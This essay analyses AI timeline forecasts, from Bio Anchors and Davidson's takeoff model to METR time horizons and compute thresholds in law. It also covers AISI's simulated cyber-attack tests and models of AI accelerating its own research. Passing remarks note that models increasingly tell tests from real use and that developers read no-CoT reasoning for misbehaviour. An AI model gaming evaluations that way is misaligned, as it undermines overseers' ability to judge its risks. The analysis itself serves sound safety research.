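
Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to all six anchors being far too low. The "horizon" is the amount of experience a model needs before its developer can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one that learns to run a company might wait months. The longer the wait, the more computation each piece of feedback requires. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her report.

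Cotra then projected when developers could afford that much compute. She assumed that, from 2025, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a million-fold. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion and at first double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed roughly every two to three years. The model gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. When she posted the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of its inputs weren't pinned down well.

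### What Davidson's model added

Bio Anchors treats AI as useless for research until it becomes transformative. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy instead simulates an economy in which AI gradually takes over tasks, including some of the work of improving chips and algorithms. In the simulation, spending on training also rises as AI becomes more useful.

Davidson needed a second threshold for this, the effective compute at which AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. His best guess, given in his summary *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is that doing all of them would take 10,000 times as much. He interpolated between the two thresholds to estimate what share of the work AI could do at each stage.

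At a steady tenfold a year, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in four years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson assumed much slower growth at first but expected the same increase to take about three years, because AI and extra investment would speed up progress along the way. This acceleration makes the forecast more sensitive to its inputs. If growth is faster than he assumed, AI starts helping with research sooner, which brings the final date forward even further.

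### Assumed and observed growth

In February 2026, Scott Alexander reviewed both models in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, drawing on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the lengthening of training runs and assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate was 200%, or threefold.

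GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's range was close to 10^35, so the distance was about twelve orders of magnitude. If N is the number of orders of magnitude and g is the yearly growth factor, the time needed is

t = N/log10(g)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Delay if the threshold is ten times higher |
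|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 1.8 years |
| 8.3-fold (3.6-fold with threefold algorithmic gains) | 13.1 | 1.1 years |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 1.0 years |

Correcting the growth rate of algorithmic progress alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years between the slowest and fastest rows. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by only one or two years.

However, Alexander's figure of 3.6 may be too high. He gives the same number for the observed growth of training compute alone, and the rates Cotra assumed from 2025 multiply to only about 2.4. Crox puts growth in Davidson's original model at 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, from 2020 to 2050, which is Cotra's median. If 3.6 is too high, the error in growth was even larger than Alexander thought.

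The observed rate is also uncertain because it depends on the disputed estimates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, effective compute would have grown 36-fold a year and covered the whole distance in under eight years.

### When the threshold matters more

An error in the growth rate shifts the forecast date more when the threshold is further away, whereas a tenfold error in the threshold shifts it by the same amount at any distance. For a capability only three orders of magnitude away, annual growth of 3.6-fold instead of 10.7-fold adds 2.5 years, and a hundredfold error in the threshold adds between 1.9 and 3.6 years, depending on the growth rate. A forecaster in 2020 therefore had most to gain from studying growth rates, but one who thinks the capability is now close has more reason to study the threshold.

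Thresholds can also be wrong by far more than a factor of ten. The medians of Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 23 years to cover at 3.6-fold growth a year and almost 13 years at 10.7-fold. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her full distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and questions whether her arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

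Crox's calculations show that changing the compute threshold for full automation can greatly change a forecast. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox changed the threshold as well as the growth rates. Davidson assumed that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox judged that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and extrapolated from their effective compute to a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

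| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth of inputs | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox considered several scenarios and settled on about 2030. The lower threshold moved the date at least as far as faster growth did, and it depends on a judgement he found hard to support with data. He thought the true share of tasks could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, or outside that range. Alexander's conclusion that one wrong parameter ruined the forecast is therefore too simple for Davidson's model, although the arithmetic supports it for Bio Anchors.

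### Independent and shared errors

Some errors in a forecast's inputs can cancel, so a forecast with many inputs isn't necessarily worse than one with few. Suppose a forecaster multiplies three yearly growth factors, for chips, spending and algorithms, and each estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.25. If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low. The logarithms of the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the typical error in the product is a factor of 1.25^√3, or about 1.5. If all three estimates are too low, the product is too low by a factor of 1.25^3, or almost 2.

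Over a decade, it also matters whether an error lasts.

| How the three errors behave | Typical error in effective compute after ten years | Error in the date at tenfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and new each year | 3.4-fold | 6 months |
| Independent, but lasting the decade | 48-fold | 1.7 years |
| All in the same direction, lasting the decade | 800-fold | 2.9 years |

The errors in Bio Anchors were mostly of the last kind. Alexander notes that the smaller ones pointed in the same direction as the large one. Cotra made the large one worse by lengthening Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, since she thought that progress on a narrow image test would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Without the adjustment, growth would have been about 4.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 21.6.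 Eighteen years is still far from 11.7, so most of the error came from the evidence she had rather than her caution. She had said openly that "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

A forecaster's sense of which date sounds reasonable can also bias every input in the same direction. One reader suggested to Alexander that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer, and that she would have changed other inputs if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed at the time, which left her little freedom. The reader answered that Cotra had found about five other ways to shorten the forecast in her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040. Neither argument settles the matter, because honest and motivated mistakes produce the same numbers.

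Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put superforecasters' median answers from 2022 into Cotra's model and kept her estimates of the compute needed.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 (superforecasters: 2024) | 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of largest training run, 2025 (superforecasters: 2024) | $1 billion | $35 million |
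| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Four of the five differences delay the date, while faster algorithmic progress brings it forward. Slower growth in spending had the largest effect. The questions didn't match Cotra's inputs exactly. For example, the chip question asked for retail prices, but large companies pay less. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, using a definition based on economic growth, their median answer was 3.75%.

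### The dispute over Bio Anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the method could not work. By Alexander's account, he thought the anchors were no guide to how much compute AI would need. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but several people could in 1920. If existing methods wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, he thought, researchers would find better ones before then.

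Earlier forecasts based on brain size give some support to his distrust, because much the same reasoning produced dates 30 years apart. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 when writing in 1988 and for 2040 when writing in 1999, while Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each chose the late 2020s in about 2000.

nostalgebraist raised a narrower objection, that Cotra's elaborate model largely restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Almost in passing, he added that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one study of image classifiers. Alexander thinks he was wrong about Moore's law but right that one or two parameters carried the result.

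Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, objected that Cotra had entered key rates as single numbers rather than distributions that change over time, which he thought made the model overconfident. For example, if the threshold is twelve orders of magnitude away, growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2020 reaches it in about 2042, while growth of 10.7-fold reaches it in about 2032. A forecaster who gave the faster rate a one in four chance would have put a 25% probability on the early 2030s, however confident she was about the threshold, whereas Cotra's model gave about 10% by 2031.

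Alexander defends much of the report, noting that compute drove progress, effective compute proved a workable measure, and no new approach had replaced deep learning by the time he wrote. He argues that correcting the growth figures would have produced a forecast that looked prescient six years later. This defence benefits from hindsight, since a critic who knows which date is now popular can look for the input that leads to it, and that date is itself a forecast. Alexander also isn't a neutral judge, because he wrote the story in *AI 2027*, a scenario that depends on similar trends.

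A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong rejected his defence. Its writer accepts that rough estimates can work when each input is off by a factor of about two, because independent errors partly cancel. As an example, the writer estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States from how often people buy cars, how long a sale takes and how many staff a dealership has. The estimate came to 6,000, but the writer puts the true number at 60,000. The suggested explanations (fewer sales staff per dealership, longer sales and idle time) would all raise the estimate, so the errors were in the same direction and did not cancel.

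The LessWrong writer mainly argues that averaging doesn't help if an input is unrelated to the answer. The evolution anchor consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, which seems irrelevant to building AI. Alexander replies in effect that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the date. To the LessWrong writer, this is like defending an economist who expects 2.5% growth after averaging in the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens. Even if the extremes cancel out, including them casts doubt on the judgement behind the other anchors.

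This is a fair criticism of the anchors, but it doesn't show that forecasts from compute are worthless. A forecaster can drop the comparison with worms and keep the growth rates, as Crox did when he worked upwards from what existing models could do. That replaces an estimate about biology with an estimate of the share of work AI can already do. The new estimate is also uncertain, but researchers can check and revise it.

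The two sides also disagree about whether reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky expected. The LessWrong writer thinks they were, because they altered how compute turns into capability. Alexander considers the change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Ho and Berg's central estimate is a tenfold gain, equivalent to about a year of progress, which supports Alexander. However, a lasting speed-up would matter much more.

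Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, offers a different defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still values the method for setting limits on when transformative AI will arrive. Training one enormous model is an inefficient way to get there, so the year in which it becomes affordable is a loose upper limit. Such a limit can be correct but of little use to someone deciding how to prepare for 2030. If *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* is right, timelines like Cotra's also guided funding at the expense of sounder beliefs.

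Cotra, who now works at METR, has kept revising her views. She reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecasts she made on 14 January for AI's software engineering in 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later. She still tended to underestimate the pace of progress, even though she knew more about current models.

### The curve behind AI 2027

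The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in 2025 with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined its equations and code. One version of the model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

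t = 4.5·(1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 = 45·(1 − 0.9^n)

The time t stays below 45 months no matter how large n becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, whatever the starting point.

The accelerating curve makes the forecast much less sensitive to the threshold. Nikola, one of the two main forecasters, thought that a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of 1.5 months, while Eli Lifland thought it needed ten years. At 167 working hours to a month, these thresholds are about 10 and 16.3 doublings away. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, they would be reached 28 months apart. On the accelerating curve, they are reached less than eight months apart. When a reader tested the code with an initial horizon of only 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

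The forecast depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months, and at 15% it would do so after 30. Yet the original model gave this figure no uncertainty, and titotal found little justification for it. METR's 11 data points couldn't justify it. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three constants, and both matched the data about equally well. One curve reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months for that year.

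The model then added an acceleration for AI's help with research, even to the curve labelled exponential. titotal ran this part backwards and found that it implied progress about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Nikola had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. The forecasters' preferred version began with a curve fitted to a benchmark of research tasks, but the code did not use the fit. It used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.

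Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors before publication and accepted parts of it. He agreed to drop an argument for acceleration that supported the opposite conclusion, and conceded that a graph his colleagues had circulated didn't represent the model. His revised version gave the 10% a range and moved his median in the preferred method to 2030. The forecasters answered that their preferred version relied less on the time horizon curve because it added separate estimates for the remaining obstacles. titotal replied that the curve still accounted for about 18 of that version's 42 months, and that most of his objections also applied to the revision.

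In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* places it in the same line of compute-based forecasts as Bio Anchors and Davidson's work. Users can set how much easier or harder each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes, and one setting makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute.

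## Do smooth trends show when AI will cross the thresholds that matter?

Governments and companies need to know when AI will cross capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a decision or a risk changes. Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would not give them those dates. One such threshold is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says a model reaches it if, without human help, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal. In August 2026 the company announced that it couldn't rule out this level for its next model, Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release.

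### How steady gains produce a sudden one

Many tasks are worth something only if every step succeeds. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. On a 50-step task, raising p from 90% to 99% increases the chance of success from about 0.5% to 60%.

In the invented example below, the model's error rate per step halves every year.

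| Year | Steps done correctly | 50-step tasks completed | 500-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.5% | Almost none |
| 1 | 95% | 8% | Almost none |
| 2 | 97.5% | 28% | Almost none |
| 3 | 98.75% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 73% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 86% | 21% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 92% | 46% |

Someone who tried the 500-step task ten times a year would probably see only failures through year 4, then two successes in year 5 and four or five in year 6, even though the error rate fell by the same proportion every year. To complete half of its attempts at a task of n steps, the model needs an error rate of about 0.69/n per step, which is 1.4% for 50 steps and 0.14% for 500. A forecaster who knew the error rate, its trend and the number of steps could therefore predict when the jump in successes would come.

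Real tasks don't fit the formula exactly. A model that notices and fixes its mistakes does better than the formula predicts, while one very hard step can stop an attempt that was going well. Figures from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, allow a rough check. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. Over ten attempts each, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22.

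If the steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, those averages would imply that Opus 4.6 finished about 21% of attempts and Mythos Preview about 46%. Opus 4.6 never finished, and Mythos Preview finished three times out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to reject the formula, but both results would be expected if some of the later steps were harder. The average number of steps was also a more useful warning than the completion rate, because Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the attack on average before any model had finished it.

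### The debate over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. On a test of simple arithmetic, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply.

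Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of the jumps. In one large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps involved just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. A sum with a five-digit answer is right only if all five digits are, so the chance of getting it right is again p^n, where p is the chance of getting each digit right and n is 5. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly.

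This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter when only a complete answer is useful. An attacker who completes 31 of 32 steps may gain nothing, so defenders have to prepare for a sudden change. The explanation is most useful to forecasters, who can track partial credit before the first complete success.

Researchers have since tried to predict scores on particular tasks from scaling laws, often by first predicting a model's loss on the correct answers from its size and data, then converting that loss into a score. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues used this method to predict the scores of large models from small ones that took about 1% as much compute. Their predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by about seven points on average on four others. *Scaling Laws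 Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling only 39% of the time. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern.

A 2026 forecast went wrong even though it extended a trend in ability rather than in compute. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters expected the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This horizon matters for safety because developers read the written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra reached 30 minutes within the year, according to an AISI estimate that covered only mathematics. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes its own result for the model as in line with that estimate.

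### The jump on AISI's hardest network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which it spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), there were 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

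The ECI showed little sign of a change this large. By Lee's figures, the index rose from 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent rate. More specialised tests showed a larger but still partial gain. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on simulated attacks with many stages rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On a test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

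A model that succeeds 76% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 11 attempts, so the true success rate could be well below 100%. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, a forecaster with only the ECI would have had no reason to expect one model to fail every time and its successor to succeed every time.

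Pass-or-fail results also don't show progress after a model crosses a threshold. Both Astra models have a perfect record on Zero Energy, but Constantin reports that the median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

Some people did expect an advance of this kind. In June, CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* reported a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI could defeat existing cyber defences within months. The Zero Energy result is consistent with that warning, although "months" is vague and a simulated network without active defenders is easier to attack than a defended one.

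### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, work to reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. These rules are simple to apply because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test of capability.

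Algorithmic progress makes training compute a less accurate stand-in for capability every year. The table shows how much compute it would take to train a model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024.

| Year | If efficiency grows threefold a year | If efficiency grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 |

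By 2026, a developer could match the 2024 model with between a ninth and a hundredth of the compute, and the legal presumption would not apply to the new model. Lawmakers who want to supervise every model with a certain ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, would have to lower the threshold each year as fast as the compute needed for that ability falls, and estimates of that rate differ widely. If they want to supervise only the few most advanced models, they would have to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

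Training compute also leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the techniques that increasingly drive gains. According to Kaplan, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also miss most 2026 Claude models.

Supporters of these rules see compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing. The AI Act fits this view, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP and can change that threshold. But the closer testing could miss a dangerous ability, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

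### Placing a threshold on a capability trend

Defenders of trend forecasting reply that a forecaster can define a threshold as a level of capability instead of an amount of compute, and read the date from a capability trend. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, suits this because people can say how long a piece of work takes.

In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. A 16-hour horizon would have to double about 3.4 times, or log2(167/16), to reach a working month of 167 hours, and about 7 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

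| Doubling time | Time to a working month | Time to a working year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months | 25 months |

At four months per doubling, setting the threshold at a working year instead of a working month delays the forecast date by over a year. The starting point matters less. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week in November 2026 and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach a working month in about seven months and a working year in about 20.

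Forecasts of this kind have had some success. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for a recent speed-up and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. The November figure is close to 40 hours, so her median was too low by a factor of about 1.7. That is less than one doubling, or about three months of progress at the recent pace.

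The date also depends on the reliability required. Metavert reports METR's spring 2026 estimates as a 12-hour horizon at 50% success and a 1.5-hour horizon at 80%, an eightfold gap. Reaching a given horizon at 80% reliability would therefore take three more doublings, or another year if each takes four months. Dates for higher standards are harder to estimate. If METR's S-shaped curve held up to 99% success, those two figures would imply a horizon of about 44 seconds at that level, ten doublings below the 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and the shape of the curve there is a guess.

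Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans has a smaller effect. METR had measured these times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress on the trend.

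Counting doublings also assumes that each one is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AIs by estimating from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This partly supports forecasts that start from 16 hours, since in that range each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty. However, few tasks are long enough to show whether the pattern continues up to tasks that take a working year.

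The largest gap is between tests and actual work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire, who knows less about the project than the regular staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one from Google's.

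| Change in the question or the data | Factor | Doublings | Delay at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working year instead of a working month | 12 | 3.6 | 14 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 8 | 3 | 12 months |
| Error in human times | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months earlier or later |
| Company research instead of benchmark tasks | 33 to 41 | 5.0 to 5.4 | 20 to 21 months |

The last row assumes that the two horizons grow equally fast. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October, which would make the delay longer. Part of the gap may come from which tasks employees choose to give AI. Even so, a threshold such as "can do a month of a researcher's work" has no single date until someone specifies the work and the success rate.

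### Abilities that have no trend yet

A model that fails every attempt at a task provides very little data for fitting a trend. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already partly do and badly for tasks it can't do at all. He expects the second group to bring most of AI's future economic gains.

Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of the AI of the day. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do only what programmers could specify in rules, shortly before neural networks made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. Later writers described AI as a way to make predictions cheaply, before chatbots and image generators appeared. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do didn't include programming or mathematics.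 Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to output over ten years, because the estimate counts only tasks that existing language models could affect.

Erdil would ask how hard each task is rather than extend a trend and, like Cotra, he starts from the human brain. He argues that a network could match the brain with about 10^15 FLOP per second to run, 10^24 FLOP to train, a lifetime of data and a good enough learning algorithm. Developers already have everything except the algorithm. Evolution produced one with at most 10^45 FLOP of search, while humanity had used between 10^26 and 10^30. Erdil treats every order of magnitude in between as equally likely to be enough. If humanity's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10%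 to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The probability depends almost entirely on the upper limit. If a search of 10^35 FLOP were certain to be enough, the same calculation would give 60% instead of 20%. Erdil's estimate is therefore no more reliable than Cotra's evolution anchor.

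His prediction about the order of abilities is easier to check. He expects AI to reach human level in science sooner than in perception, because human senses and movement evolved over a very long time and scientific reasoning did not. This contradicts economists who listed scientific skill as protection against automation. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems could answer expert questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count objects in an image or reason about physical space, which fits his prediction.

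GPT-5.6 Sol could already complete some attacks on Irregular's tests, so AISI's result is not a clear example of what Erdil describes. Extrapolating from those partial successes might have given some warning. When an ability has no partial successes, there is no trend to extrapolate. An index can't supply one, because a benchmark on which every model scores zero doesn't help to rank the models.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare their responses in advance and tie them to observable events, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also want monitoring that can detect sudden breaks as well as follow trends, and they consider annual assessments too slow if such abilities arrive in the late 2020s. GPT-5.6 Sol was still a current model in August. Less than four months later, AISI reported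 that its successor had solved the network that Sol had failed to solve in every attempt.

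## Can a trend be extrapolated once AI helps to build the next AI?

Anyone who extends a past trend in algorithmic progress assumes that research effort will keep producing results as it did before. Until recently, nearly all of that effort came from people. AI companies hired more researchers every year while improvements became harder to find. These roughly offset each other, so efficiency grew steadily. AI that does research changes this balance, because each improvement in AI also adds to the research effort behind the next one.

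### The standard model of research

Economists commonly describe research with the equation

growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given time. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, since some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A halves the pace for the same effort.

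If R grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times R's, as in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's study of compute slowdowns. A forecaster can then extend the trend.

Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes, with a new constant k,

growth rate of A = k·A^(λ−β)

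Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ − β is +0.1, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. If λ − β is −0.1, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%. The table shows how long A takes to grow in each case if the first doubling takes about six months.

| Total rise in A | λ − β = +0.1 | λ = β | λ − β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
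| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 26 months | 30 months | 35 months |
| 1,024-fold (10 doublings) | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 67 months | 120 months | 251 months |

After five doublings, the cases are only a few months apart. Estimates of algorithmic progress are far too rough to detect that gap, so a forecaster couldn't tell from those years which path AI was on. After 20 doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are more than 15 years apart. With λ − β at +0.1, the formula gives infinite efficiency after seven and a half years, so something it leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

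*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model, in which AI research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without self-amplification. If companies share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no company would do so on its own.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

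The ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, with a ratio above 1 meaning that it speeds up. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates this ratio for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each change improves the program's rating and record how many tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI converted the rating gains into equivalent gains in computing time and used the number of tests as the measure of effort.

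The estimated ratio was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12. A λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.6 would produce the same ratio and make λ − β equal to −0.1, the slowing case in the table. But the range also includes ratios above 1.

For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the median estimates were above 1, but not significantly. Each estimate relied on a single average growth rate and a count of published authors. Epoch AI also warns that its model includes only intellectual work. Faster hardware may have let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than these ratios suggest.

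Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson object, according to Ho's review for Epoch AI, that some estimates assume too little algorithmic progress, at only threefold a year. When research effort grows steadily, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by that of R, so a higher estimate of A's growth raises the ratio proportionally. Replacing threefold with Ho's guess of tenfold multiplies the ratio by ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, which raises an estimate of 0.8 to 1.7. Ho adds that gains which depend on scale are a reason to lower the ratio, because AI researchers couldn't obtain them without larger training runs.

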